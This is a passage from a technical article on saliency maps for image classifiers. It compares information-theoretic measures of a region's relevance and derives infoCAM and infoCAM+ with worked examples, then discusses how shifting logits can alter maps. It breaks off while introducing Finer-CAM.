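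The PMI is still a reasonable measure of information, but Good treats information and evidence as related but different. For example, one might want information about Queen Anne, but evidence about whether she is dead. Anyone who says a heat map shows support for a label is making a claim about evidence.

Like the PMI, the weight of evidence for a true hypothesis can be negative for a single image, but Good credits Turing with the observation that its expected value is never negative. Turing also found that if the weight follows a normal distribution with a mean of $\mu$ nats when the hypothesis is true, its variance must be $2\mu$. Under that distribution, a region with an average weight of 1 nat for the correct class would count against that class in about 24% of images. So a region that looks misleading in a few heat maps may still be informative across the dataset.

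*Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) proposed using weight of evidence to explain classifiers. One attraction is that the weights of successive pieces of evidence can be added, as long as each is calculated given the pieces before it. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026) say in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* that few have taken it up. Their examples include two on images, which weigh concepts instead of pixels. Yi and colleagues mention another image method, prediction difference analysis, which scores a patch by how much it changes the log odds of a class.

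One obstacle to using the measure is that it requires a rival hypothesis. *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* (2014) points out that the usual form can only compare a hypothesis with its negation. If the labels are two kinds of bird, the rival is obvious, but with 1,000 classes someone has to choose it.

### What a region does to a network's output

All the quantities so far, if we calculate them with the true probabilities, describe photographs and their labels. They would be the same if nobody had ever trained a network. The remaining quantity describes one particular network: how much does its output for the label depend on these pixels? Let $f_y(x)$ be that output, which can be a logit or a probability. One version of the contribution is

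$$C_y(R) = f_y(x) - \mathbb{E}\left[f_y(x'_R, x_{\bar R})\right],$$

where $x'_R$ is the content of the same region in another image, chosen at random. There are other ways to remove a region, and they can give different answers. A class activation map also gives a region's contribution to the logit, but the region then consists of cells and not pixels.

Suppose one network classifies the birds by shape alone and another by background alone. The background contributes nothing to the first network's output and a lot to the second's. The mutual information between the background and the label is 0.53 bits in both cases, because the photographs are the same.

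A region can also affect the output without carrying any information about the label. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, trained a linear model on simulated data in which two features were nearly identical and unrelated to the target. The model learned to add 0.36 times one feature and subtract 0.36 times the other, so the two terms cancelled out on the unshuffled data. Shuffling one of the features stopped the terms from cancelling and made the predictions worse, so that feature appeared important.

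A network's output best describes the world when its probabilities are accurate. If two labels are equally common, the difference between their logits is then the whole image's weight of evidence for one label over the other. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) gives a condition, based on Good's work, for interpreting a model's log ratio this way. For example, a log ratio of 3 bits must occur eight times as often under one hypothesis as under the other. An overconfident network doesn't meet this condition, so its logit differences describe only the network.

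### Copies, parity and an ignored background

Three small cases show how much the five quantities can differ. In the first, the label is one bit and two regions both display it, but the network reads only the first region. In the second, an image contains two squares, each of which is red or blue with equal probability, and the label is whether their colours match. In this parity problem, either square alone leaves the two labels equally likely, but both together determine the label. The third case is the bird photographs, with a network that ignores the background. All three networks always give the correct label a probability of 1.

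The last column of the table gives the average fall in that probability when a region from a random image replaces the original. The other columns are in bits. Where there are two values, the first applies when the background suits the bird and the second when it doesn't.

| Region | Mutual information | PMI with correct label | Weight of evidence for correct label over the other | Information added to the rest | Contribution to the network's output |
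|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 1 | 1 | infinite | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second copy | 1 | 1 | infinite | 0 | 0 |
| Either square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Background | 0.53 | 0.85 or −2.32 | 3.17 or −3.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Bird | 1 | 1 | infinite | 0.47 | 0.5 |

Redundancy is information that several regions each carry. *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (2026) gives the example of a cat's head and tail, which tend to appear together because both come from a cat. If either is enough to identify the animal, neither adds information about the label once the other is seen. A map of the information each region adds to the rest of the image would then be blank at both the head and the tail, even though the image leaves no doubt about the label.

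The squares illustrate synergy, which is information that only a combination of regions carries. In this example, a map of each region's own information would be blank. Ewald and colleagues conclude that no single score can measure both the information a feature carries by itself and the information it adds to the others. Readers therefore can't infer from a value of zero that a region is irrelevant unless they know which of the two the map measures.

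### Choosing a quantity for a purpose

Two papers evaluating explanation methods argue that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. Their test case is the suppressor, a feature that has no association with the target but helps a model interpret another feature. Suppose the brightness of an object distinguishes two classes, but the lighting varies between photographs. A patch of background that shows only the lighting would carry no information about the label by itself, but a good classifier would use it to correct the object's brightness. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many popular methods performed poorly on simulated data with suppressors. The follow-up, *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), warns that highlighting such features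 can lead people to misunderstand a model.

That concern is reasonable if the user wants to know where the label shows up in the image. As a general definition, though, it awkwardly implies that neither square in the parity case is important. Ewald and colleagues instead choose the definition to suit the question. A doctor who wants to know which biomarkers go with a disease needs each marker's own association with it. If the doctor is deciding whether a test is worth doing once all the other results are in, the relevant measure is what the marker adds to them.

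The true-distribution quantities are the relevant ones for auditing a dataset, since the aim is to find shortcuts before a network learns them. In *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024), Halder, Hamman and colleagues audited Waterbirds, a real dataset much like the imaginary one above. They estimated how much information about the label is in the background but not in the bird, and vice versa. The background scored 0.167 and the bird almost zero. After they balanced the dataset so that every combination of bird and background was equally common, the background's score fell to 0.0001, and a network's accuracy on the worst-performing combination rose from 29.75% to 86.60%.

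The comparison between the two datasets is informative, but the estimated amounts of information are not credible. A classifier that is right at least 86.6% of the time on every combination of bird and background must get at least 0.43 bits from the balanced images, but the estimates for those images total only about 0.035 bits. Halder and colleagues probably lost most of the information when they reduced each bird and each background to one of a few clusters. They acknowledge that small changes to a dataset can greatly affect the values.

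Auditing a model is different, because a shortcut in the data does no harm if the network ignores it. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examined 26 methods that score parts of an input by removing them. They showed that the scores measure information if the model's probabilities are the true ones and the method averages the model's output over what the removed part could have contained, given the part that remains. The output for a region by itself is then $p(y \mid x_R)$. Adding the region to an empty image changes the log probability of the label by the region's PMI, and removing it from the full image changes it by the information the region adds to the rest. Averaging these changes over the dataset gives the corresponding mutual informations.

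These conditions also give credit to regions that the network does not use. If the bird is removed from a photograph with water in it, the method fills the gap with birds that occur on water, 90% of which are waterbirds. The network that ignores the background then gives an average output of 0.9 for "waterbird", so the background gets a PMI of 0.85 bits, although changing it would never change a prediction. Covert and colleagues recognise this problem. They hold that no single quantity is right, and suggest other ways of removing features for users who care about how the model calculates its predictions.

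Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, showed the same effect in a model that predicted deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but it still received credit from a method that respects correlations in the data. They argue that the choice between scores that are true to the model and scores that are true to the data depends on the purpose. For rejected loan applicants, they recommend scores that are true to the model. In a simulation, changing the features that these scores ranked highest reduced the predicted risk of default much faster than changing those that the data-based scores ranked highest. Data-based scores were better for finding the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated drug response.

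The loan experiment measures changes in the model's output and the gene experiment measures the recovery of true causes, so each favours the method it is used to recommend. But the measures differ because the two users want different things, which is the point of the argument. Users don't always have a choice. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates feature importance from data and predictions without access to the model, so it can only be true to the data.

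None of the five quantities is quite right for finding an object. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) proved in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* that even the exact probability of a label given each patch may not be enough to separate an object from its background. Their example is a duck on water. Photographs of ducks show water more often than feet, so water can be the better predictor of the label. Any threshold low enough to include the feet then also includes the water. The PMI has the same problem because it ranks patches for a given label in the same order as the probability does.

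The weight of evidence partly solves this problem. If water appears in 80% of duck photographs, 70% of goose photographs and 5% of dog photographs, it provides 4 bits of evidence for a duck over a dog but only 0.2 bits for a duck over a goose. Comparing ducks with geese would therefore remove most of the water from the map. It might also remove the feet, since geese have webbed feet too.

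## The informative class activation map

A trained classifier gives the PMI of a whole image with each label, and a class activation map splits each label's logit into contributions from cells. InfoCAM combines the two. PMI can't be split by location, but Qin and colleagues noticed that the difference between one label's PMI and the average PMI of the other labels can be.

### Splitting the evidence by location

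In this example, an image's last feature maps have four cells, which cover an animal's ear, its fur, some grass and a collar. The classifier has three equally frequent labels and no bias terms. The table gives each cell's contribution to each logit, including the pooling factor.

| Cell | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Fur | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Grass | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Collar | 0 | 1 | 0 |
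| Logit | 5 | 4 | −2 |
| Probability | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.001 |
| PMI (nats) | 0.78 | −0.22 | −6.22 |

The last row comes from the earlier formula for balanced labels, which subtracts the log-sum-exp of all the logits from the label's logit and adds $\log M$. The label's logit is a sum over cells, and $\log M$ is the same for every image. The log-sum-exp term, which is 5.31 here, doesn't separate into one term per cell, because each logit in it is a sum of cell contributions, which makes the term the logarithm of a sum of products. Applying the whole formula to each cell as if it were the only one gives PMIs with "cat" of 0.96, 0.38, 0 and −0.45 nats. These add up to 0.88, not 0.78.

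However, the log-sum-exp term is the same for every label, so subtracting one PMI from another removes it. Qin and colleagues subtract the average PMI of all the other labels:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y) - \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{y' \neq y} \mathrm{PMI}(x,y') = n(x)_y - \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{y' \neq y} n(x)_{y'} .$$

For "cat", the left side is 0.78 minus the average of −0.22 and −6.22, which is 4 nats. The right side is 5 minus the average of 4 and −2, which is also 4. The right side contains only logits, and each logit is a sum over cells.

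Changing the classifier can also avoid the problem. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) treats the location of the cue as a hidden variable in the probability model, so the map is part of what the network learns. This requires training a new model, whereas infoCAM works on any existing network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer.

### The score of a region

Let $L_y(R)$ be the contribution of region $R$ to the logit of label $y$, which is the sum of the class activation map over the cells in $R$, divided by the number of cells $Z$ in the whole grid. The infoCAM score of the region is

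$$S_y(R) = L_y(R) - \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{y' \neq y} L_{y'}(R) .$$

The next table compares the CAM for "cat" with the infoCAM scores. The two middle columns subtract one rival at a time, and infoCAM is their average.

| Cell | CAM for cat | Cat minus dog | Cat minus car | InfoCAM for cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Fur | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Grass | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collar | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
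| Whole image | 5 | 1 | 7 | 4 |

The CAM gives the ear and the fur equal values, and the grass half that value. In infoCAM the ear scores twice as high as the fur, because fur also supports "dog". The grass drops to zero because it supports all three labels equally, and the collar becomes slight evidence against a cat. The four scores add up to 4 nats, which is the PMI difference for the whole image.

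The score has a simpler form. If $\bar L(R)$ is the region's average contribution over all $M$ labels, the contributions to the other labels add up to $M \bar L(R) - L_y(R)$. Substituting this gives

$$S_y(R) = \frac{M}{M-1}\left( L_y(R) - \bar L(R) \right).$$

InfoCAM is therefore the difference between a region's ordinary contribution to a label and its average contribution across all labels, multiplied by a constant. The constant is 1.5 for three labels and 1.005 for 200. Because the average is subtracted, a region's scores across all the labels add up to zero. The ear, for example, scores 3 for "cat", 0 for "dog" and −3 for "car".

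Two later methods use the same subtraction, although neither paper cites Qin and colleagues. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) subtracts the average of the other logits before calculating a Grad-CAM map. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) defines a "ContrastiveCAM", whose averaged version is infoCAM without the factor $M/(M-1)$.

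If the network's probabilities are accurate, the logit differences mean that the example image provides 1 nat of evidence for a cat over a dog and 7 nats for a cat over a car. The infoCAM total of 4 nats is the average of these two weights of evidence.

An average loses information about the prediction. Setpal and Liu prove that the separate maps for the pairs of labels determine the label's probability exactly. In the example, this probability is $1/(1 + e^{-1} + e^{-7})$, or 0.73. If the evidence were 4 nats against each rival, the infoCAM total would be the same, but the probability would be 0.96.

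The average also differs from the evidence for a cat over everything else. Conti and colleagues compare a hypothesis with its negation, and by that measure the image provides 1.69 nats for "cat" over "not cat". This is below the average of 4 because nearly all the probability of "not cat" belongs to "dog", the stronger rival. The log odds of "cat" against "not cat" contain a log-sum-exp over the rivals, so they can't be split by cell either. Averaging over the rivals one at a time makes the split possible, but gives "car" as much influence as "dog".

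As a result, the sign of an infoCAM total can differ from the sign of the PMI. The total for "dog" is 4 minus the average of 5 and −2, or 2.5 nats, even though the image makes "dog" slightly less likely. The total is positive because the image supports "dog" much better than it supports "car".

A score of zero is ambiguous too. The grass adds 1 to every logit, which doesn't change any probability. A cell that added 1 to "cat", 2 to "dog" and 0 to "car" would also score zero for "cat", but it would raise "dog" relative to "cat" and "cat" relative to "car".

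### Several feature maps, pooling and biases

Qin and colleagues write their equations for a network with a single feature map and state that the results also hold for several. The general case only requires summing over the feature maps, as in an ordinary CAM. But with one feature map, infoCAM would be almost pointless. Every label's CAM would be the same map multiplied by a different weight, so infoCAM would rank the cells in the same order as CAM or in the reverse order, unless it was zero everywhere. The method can separate ears from fur only because different features have different weights for each label.

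With several feature maps, infoCAM is a CAM with adjusted weights:

$$\tilde w_k^y = w_k^y - \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{y' \neq y} w_k^{y'} .$$

These weights depend on the network and not on the image, so they need to be calculated only once. After that, drawing an infoCAM map takes no more computation than drawing an ordinary CAM.

Like Zhou and colleagues, Qin and colleagues leave out the pooling factor. This doesn't change the relative scores of regions, but the scores are in nats only if one puts the factor back. Setpal and Liu start from HiResCAM, a variant of CAM that multiplies each value in each feature map by the gradient of the logit with respect to that value. In a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, this gradient is $w_k^y/Z$, so it already includes the pooling factor.

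Biases are harder to handle because they have no location. If the network has them, the PMI difference for the whole image is the sum of the cell scores plus the label's bias minus the average bias of the other labels. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which draws maps of where a network detects a concept, gives every cell an equal share of the bias. The map then adds up to the logit, and a large bias is less likely to give every value in the map the same sign.

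InfoCAM could also account for the bias term by adding a constant to every cell, but this would credit each patch of the image with something that does not depend on the image. It could also change which cells exceed a fixed fraction of the maximum, and therefore the bounding box. It seems better to report the bias term separately.

Unequal label frequencies add another constant. With an ordinary softmax, the difference between two logits (biases included) gives the log odds after seeing the image. Adding $\log p(y')/p(y)$ converts the log odds of $y$ over $y'$ into a weight of evidence, an identity that Conti and colleagues use. If 90% of the animals in an area are dogs and 10% are foxes, a photograph that gives both labels the same logit provides 2.2 nats of evidence for a fox. No cell's contribution includes those 2.2 nats. The PC-softmax makes this correction during training, but Qin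 and colleagues used the ordinary softmax for their maps because their datasets were balanced.

### How much the subtraction changes the map

InfoCAM looks quite different from CAM in the four-cell example, but the two are often nearly the same on real networks with many labels. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, drew Grad-CAM maps for a classifier of 200 bird species and found that subtracting the average of the other classes barely changed the maps.

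Piland and colleagues measured the difference on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and compared Grad-CAM with their version of the subtraction. The mean squared difference was below 0.001 on all four networks, or a typical difference of at most about 3% of the scale. Subtracting the strongest rival instead of the average gave mean squared differences of 0.03 to 0.09. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so this comparison covers only the positive parts of the maps.

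Eriksson and colleagues attribute the similarity to the tiny factor that multiplies the contribution of each of the other classes. This can't be the whole explanation, because the factor is one divided by the number of other classes, so the result is their average contribution. If most of them had large positive contributions at a cell, that average would be large too. The contributions must roughly cancel, perhaps because of how networks learn.

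For one training image with correct label $y$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weight of feature $k$ for label $m$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_k^m} = \left( p(m \mid x) - [m = y] \right) \bar g_k ,$$

where $\bar g_k$ is the average of feature map $k$, and $[m = y]$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The probabilities add up to 1 and exactly one label is correct, so the gradients for all the labels add up to zero. Plain gradient descent can raise a feature's weight for one label only by lowering its weights for others by the same total amount.

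*Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves that training does not change the sum of each feature's weights over the labels. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for exact arithmetic and studies how rounding errors can change the sum.

The average weight therefore keeps its initial value. If a new network has independent random weights for 200 labels, their average over the labels is typically about 14 times smaller than a single weight, and training usually makes the individual weights larger. The average contribution $\bar L(R)$ is then close to zero, and infoCAM is close to an ordinary CAM multiplied by $M/(M-1)$.

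The argument does not hold for optimisers such as Adam, which scale the step for each weight separately and so do not conserve the sum. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights during training, pushes the average even closer to zero. In Qin and colleagues' tests on bird photographs, the subtraction alone raised localisation accuracy by five percentage points on one network but lowered it slightly on another. The subtraction should matter most when the average weight is large, for example because someone has trained the network to produce misleading maps, which is the case Piland and colleagues designed their method for.

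### InfoCAM+

Qin and colleagues also propose a variant that subtracts the contribution to a single label, the one the region supports least:

$$S_y^{+}(R) = L_y(R) - \min_m L_m(R) .$$

They call this a simplification, but it behaves differently. In the example, "car" has the lowest contribution from both the ear and the fur, so these cells score 4 and 3 for "cat". The grass scores 0. The collar also scores 0, because "cat" ties with "car" for the lowest contribution there.

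An infoCAM+ score is never negative, because the label itself is one of the candidates for the minimum. A region that counts against the label more than against any other label scores zero, as does a region that makes no difference, so the map can't show evidence against a label.

The reference label in the formula can also change from one region to the next. Suppose the photograph shows a road instead of the grass, and the road adds 0 to "cat", −1 to "dog" and 2 to "car".

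| Cell | Cat | Dog | Car | InfoCAM for cat | InfoCAM+, lowest label in each region | InfoCAM+, lowest label in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 2 | 0 | −2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Fur | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Road | 0 | −1 | 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −2 |
| Collar | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the cells | 4 | 2 | −1 | 3.5 | 8 | 5 |
| Image as one region | 4 | 2 | −1 | 3.5 | 5 | 5 |

The road is mainly evidence for a car, and infoCAM gives it a negative score for "cat". InfoCAM+ compares "cat" with the lowest-scoring label in each region, which is "dog" at the road and "car" at the ear, so the road appears to support "cat" by 1 nat. The four cells add up to 8 nats, but treating the whole image as one region gives only 5. In general, the lowest total that any label has over several regions is at least the sum of the lowest scores in each region. The infoCAM+ scores of disjoint regions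 that cover the image therefore add up to more than the score of the whole, unless a single label is the lowest, or tied for the lowest, in all of them.

The paper's wording describes a slightly different method, in which the reference is the most unlikely label "according to the classifier's outputs". This suggests choosing one label for the entire image. The last column of the table does this, with "car" as the reference throughout. Its scores can be negative, add up correctly, and have a clear meaning as shares of the evidence for a cat over a car. The formula and the wording agree only if the same label has the lowest logit and the lowest contribution from every region.

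### From scores to a bounding box

Qin and colleagues use the scores to find objects. Given an image and a label, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the network once and keep the last feature maps.
2. Slide a square window across the grid and calculate the infoCAM or infoCAM+ score of the region it covers at each position.
3. Keep the positions whose score is more than 20% of the highest score.
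4. Find the largest connected group among them and draw the smallest box that contains it.
5. Enlarge the box to the scale of the original image.

The 20% threshold and the use of the largest connected group come from Zhou and colleagues. InfoCAM adds the subtraction and the window. In the original four-cell example, without a window, the CAM threshold is 0.4, so the ear, the fur and the grass all pass. The infoCAM threshold is 0.6, so only the ear and the fur pass. A box around the passing cells would include grass with the CAM but might avoid it with infoCAM.

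The window smooths the map. Its InfoCAM score is the sum of its cells' scores, so a cell with a low score can pass the threshold if its neighbours score highly. This helps the box cover a whole bird and not only its head. Qin and colleagues chose the window size separately for each dataset and, for the bird photographs, for each network. With infoCAM+, the window also affects which label serves as the reference, because the minimum applies to the window as a whole.

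Overlapping windows count most cells more than once, so their scores no longer add up to the evidence in the image. Suppose the ear, fur, grass and collar lie in a row, with scores of 3, 1.5, 0 and −0.5. Windows of two cells then have scores of 4.5, 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 5.5 nats, although the image's total is 4. The overlap doesn't matter for drawing a box, but reading the map as amounts of evidence requires single cells or regions that don't overlap.

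### Several labels in one image

A softmax treats labels as rivals, which makes little sense for a photograph that contains both a cat and a car. Classifiers for such images usually apply a sigmoid to each logit separately:

$$p(y \text{ present} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-n(x)_y)} .$$

Qin and colleagues extended infoCAM to this case and tried it on a double-digit version of the MNIST handwritten digits.

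A sigmoid is the same as a softmax over two options, "present" with a logit of $n(x)_y$ and "absent" with a logit of zero. Every cell contributes zero to the logit for "absent", the only alternative, so subtracting these contributions changes nothing and infoCAM reduces to the ordinary CAM. Setpal and Liu prove the equivalent result for two-class classifiers, showing that a map for a single logit with a sigmoid already compares the classes.

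The same cell can therefore mean different things in the two kinds of network. Grass that adds 1 to the logits of "cat", "dog" and "car" has no effect in a softmax classifier, but in a sigmoid classifier it is evidence that each of the three is present. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) uses this difference to draw maps for softmax classifiers. It adds a second branch with a sigmoid for each class, then chooses the label with the original softmax branch and draws the map with the sigmoid branch.

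The correction for label frequency matters more here because most labels are absent from most images. If a label is present in 20% of images, a logit of zero puts its probability at 50%, which is already 1.39 nats of evidence for its presence. As before, this constant does not belong to any particular region of the image.

### What the score measures

InfoCAM fully fits only one of the five meanings of "information in a region", the region's contribution to a network's output. Here, that output is the label's logit minus the average of the other logits. Setting the last feature maps to zero in all of a region's cells lowers this output by exactly the region's score. Erasing the corresponding pixels would have a different effect, because each cell also depends on pixels outside the square it covers.

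If the network's probabilities are accurate, the scores for the whole image, plus any bias and frequency terms, also give an average weight of evidence. The derivation doesn't show this for part of an image. In the earlier example with two copies of the label, the copy that the network ignores scores zero, although its weight of evidence is infinite.

InfoCAM measures a region's share in one network's calculation, not what the region adds to the rest of the image. If two regions are copies of each other and the network gives them equal weight, each gets half of the total score, even though neither adds anything once the other is known. The score's unit has its usual meaning only for the total.

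## Why evidence for a label depends on the comparison class

The probabilities from a softmax classifier depend only on the differences between its logits. Adding the same function of the image to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that function depends only on a corner of the photograph. In the toy network, changing one feature's weight by the same amount for every class changed a class activation map without changing any prediction. Comparing a label with other labels prevents such changes from affecting the map, but someone has to choose the other labels.

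### Redrawing a map without changing a prediction

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) studies maps that score each pixel by how fast the label's logit changes with that pixel. By shift invariance, adding any function of the image $g(x)$ to every logit $n(x)_y$ leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged. But it also adds $\nabla g(x)$ to the gradient of every logit, so a map built on one logit can look like almost anything.

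Srinivas and Fleuret offer an explanation for why such maps usually look sensible. They point out that, if the classes are equally common, one can read the logit of class $y$ as the log of $p(x \mid y)$ plus a constant. The classifier then contains a rough model of what images of each class look like. They suggest that logit gradients look sensible when this model resembles the real images. To test this, they trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra loss term that improved or worsened the resemblance. Gradients from the improved network were better at finding pixels that could be removed without hurting accuracy, even when an ordinary network classified the altered images. Gradients from the worsened network did worst. Improving the resemblance also lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%.

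On this reading, a single logit combines how typical the image is of photographs in general with how strongly it supports the label. Subtracting another class's logit removes the typicality and leaves $\log p(x \mid y)/p(x \mid y')$, the weight of evidence. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to explain classifiers.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made such a change to VGG19, a network trained on ImageNet. They summed the activations of all the feature maps in the top left cell of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. Before the change, Grad-CAM highlighted the ball in a photograph of a soccer ball, but afterwards it highlighted the top left corner. The map for "maze" on the same photograph also moved to that corner, as did the map for a photograph of a dog.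 The predictions and the Grad-CAM maps built on the softmax outputs stayed the same.

More training would not repair the altered network, because the loss does not depend on the added term and so has zero gradient with respect to it. Lerma and Lucas warn that anyone with access to a model repository could make this change, and that it would be hard to notice.

The result in the corner is puzzling because Grad-CAM averages each feature map's gradients over all the cells. The change should therefore raise every feature map's weight equally and brighten the cells with the highest total activation, which need not be in the corner. The experiment's code may instead have multiplied gradients and activations cell by cell, as HiResCAM does. Either method would change the map without changing the predictions.

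InfoCAM is immune to these changes. Suppose that someone adds an amount $c(R)$ to the contribution of region $R$ to every logit. Setpal and Liu prove that the probabilities stay the same whatever amounts one adds at the different cells. The infoCAM score becomes

$$L_y(R) + c(R) - \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{y' \neq y} \left( L_{y'}(R) + c(R) \right) = S_y(R),$$

because the sum contains $M-1$ copies of $c(R)$. In the example with an ear, fur, grass and a collar, adding 5 to every class at the grass raises the three logits from 5, 4 and −2 to 10, 9 and 3. "Cat" keeps its probability of 0.731. The CAM for "cat" changes from 2, 2, 1, 0 to 2, 2, 6, 0 and now peaks on the grass. InfoCAM gives the grass 6 minus the average of 6 and 6, which is still 0. InfoCAM+ doesn't change either, since the lowest contribution rises by the same 5.

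### Shifts in ordinary networks

One could reply that nobody builds networks like this on purpose. Plain gradient descent never changes the sum of a feature's weights over the classes, and Piland and colleagues found that subtracting the average barely changed the Grad-CAM maps of ordinary networks.

Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, report much larger effects with other kinds of map. They froze a network's features and trained only a final linear layer, called a probe. To score a map, they joined photographs of different classes into a grid and measured what share of the positive evidence for a class fell on the photograph of that class. They first constructed two probes with identical predictions and mapped each using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a logit back through the network and divides it among the inputs. One probe scored 65.7% and the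 other 11.9%.

That pair shows only what is possible, so Gairola and colleagues also tested what training produces. They trained probes in two ways, with the usual cross-entropy loss and with a separate sigmoid for each class, which is not shift-invariant. With the sigmoids, the LRP score rose from 52% to 92% on one set of features and from 19% to 51% on another. Grad-CAM did not improve consistently on conventional networks.

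These gains are large, but shift invariance may not be the cause. The two losses produce classifiers that differ by more than a shift. A sigmoid classifier has to give low logits to every class absent from an image, which probably lowers the weights of common features for every class and leaves less positive evidence on the wrong photographs. A cleaner test would subtract the average class weights from the cross-entropy probe and redraw its maps.

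Switching to sigmoids seems to have little effect on CAM itself. *Beyond Softmax* measured how often both the label and the box around the object were right on ImageNet. Drawing the CAM from a sigmoid branch raised this figure from 43.13% to 43.14% for VGG-16 and from 47.69% to 49.44% for ResNet-50.

Shifts may matter more when the map is part of the training objective. To stop a network relying on the background, some methods penalise high map values outside the object. If the penalty applies to one logit's map, training can reduce the penalty by shifting every class's map together, which leaves the network's use of the background unchanged. Setpal and Liu suggest that this is why two such methods helped on Waterbirds, which has two classes, but not on ImageNet, which has 1,000. On ImageNet photographs with replaced backgrounds, the two methods reached 73.8% and 74.8% accuracy, compared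 with 74.8% for ordinary training and 75.8% for Setpal and Liu's own method, which penalises differences between the classes' maps.

However, these figures are for maps of 7 by 7 cells. With 14 by 14 cells, the two older methods beat ordinary training, with 75.2% and 75.8% against 74.7%, so the explanation for their failure looks doubtful. Setpal and Liu's method was still ahead at 76.8%.

### Explaining the probability instead of the logit

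A map can also avoid shifts by explaining the softmax output. Let $u$ be a pixel or a value in a feature map. The derivative of the label's probability is

$$\frac{\partial p_y}{\partial u} = p_y (1-p_y) \left[ \frac{\partial n_y}{\partial u} - \sum_{y' \neq y} \alpha_{y'} \frac{\partial n_{y'}}{\partial u} \right], \qquad \alpha_{y'} = \frac{p_{y'}}{1-p_y}.$$

The weights $\alpha_{y'}$ add up to 1, so anything that affects all the logits equally cancels. The bracket compares the label with the other labels, each weighted by its share of the remaining probability. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) proposed this weighted comparison and showed that, for Grad-CAM and several other methods, it gives the same map as explaining the probability, up to a constant factor.

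The drawback is that the factor in front shrinks as the classifier becomes confident. It is 0.25 when the probability is one half, but only about 0.0001 when the probability is 0.9999, so the gradients nearly vanish. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, conclude that Grad-CAM may do better with logits for this reason. They prefer probabilities for methods that add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, because the gradients don't vanish everywhere on the path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) supports this preference for one path method. Switching from the probability to the logit lowered that method's faithfulness score in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier.

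For Grad-CAM, the small factor is the same at every cell, so it affects numerical precision but not the relative values in the map. Explaining the log odds, $\log p_y/(1-p_y)$, removes the factor, because their derivative is exactly the bracket.

In a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, the weighted score of a region is $L_y(R) - \sum_{y' \neq y} \alpha_{y'} L_{y'}(R)$. In the four-cell example, "dog" has 99.75% of the probability not assigned to "cat", so the map is nearly the "cat" map minus the "dog" map. Its scores add up to 1.01 nats, while the log odds of "cat" are 1.00 nats. The difference is the entropy of the weights $\alpha_{y'}$, which is small when one rival label has nearly all the weight.

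The weighted map therefore approximately divides the log odds of "cat" against "not cat" among the cells. An exact division is impossible because the log odds contain a log-sum-exp. But the weights depend on the whole image, so if something elsewhere in the photograph changes which rival is strongest, the ear's score changes too, even if the ear's contributions to the logits stay the same.

### Choosing the rival

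In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), LRP produced the same map for "zebra" and "African elephant" on a photograph of both animals. Two versions of LRP that contrasted the label with other classes highlighted only the animal named by the label.

The next table applies different comparisons to the four-cell example. The scores are for "cat", before any step that sets negative values to zero.

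| Cell | Average of the others (infoCAM) | Least supported (infoCAM+) | Most similar, full subtraction | Most similar, 60% subtraction | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Fur | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Grass after adding 5 to every class | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Collar | −0.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.6 | −1.00 |

The 60% column follows Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*. Their method compares the label with similar classes, to find the details that tell them apart. One of their examples is the blue grosbeak, a bird whose blue body resembles that of the grandala. Grad-CAM highlights the body for both species, although the main difference is in the wings. For a linear final layer, the Finer-CAM map is, up to a constant factor,

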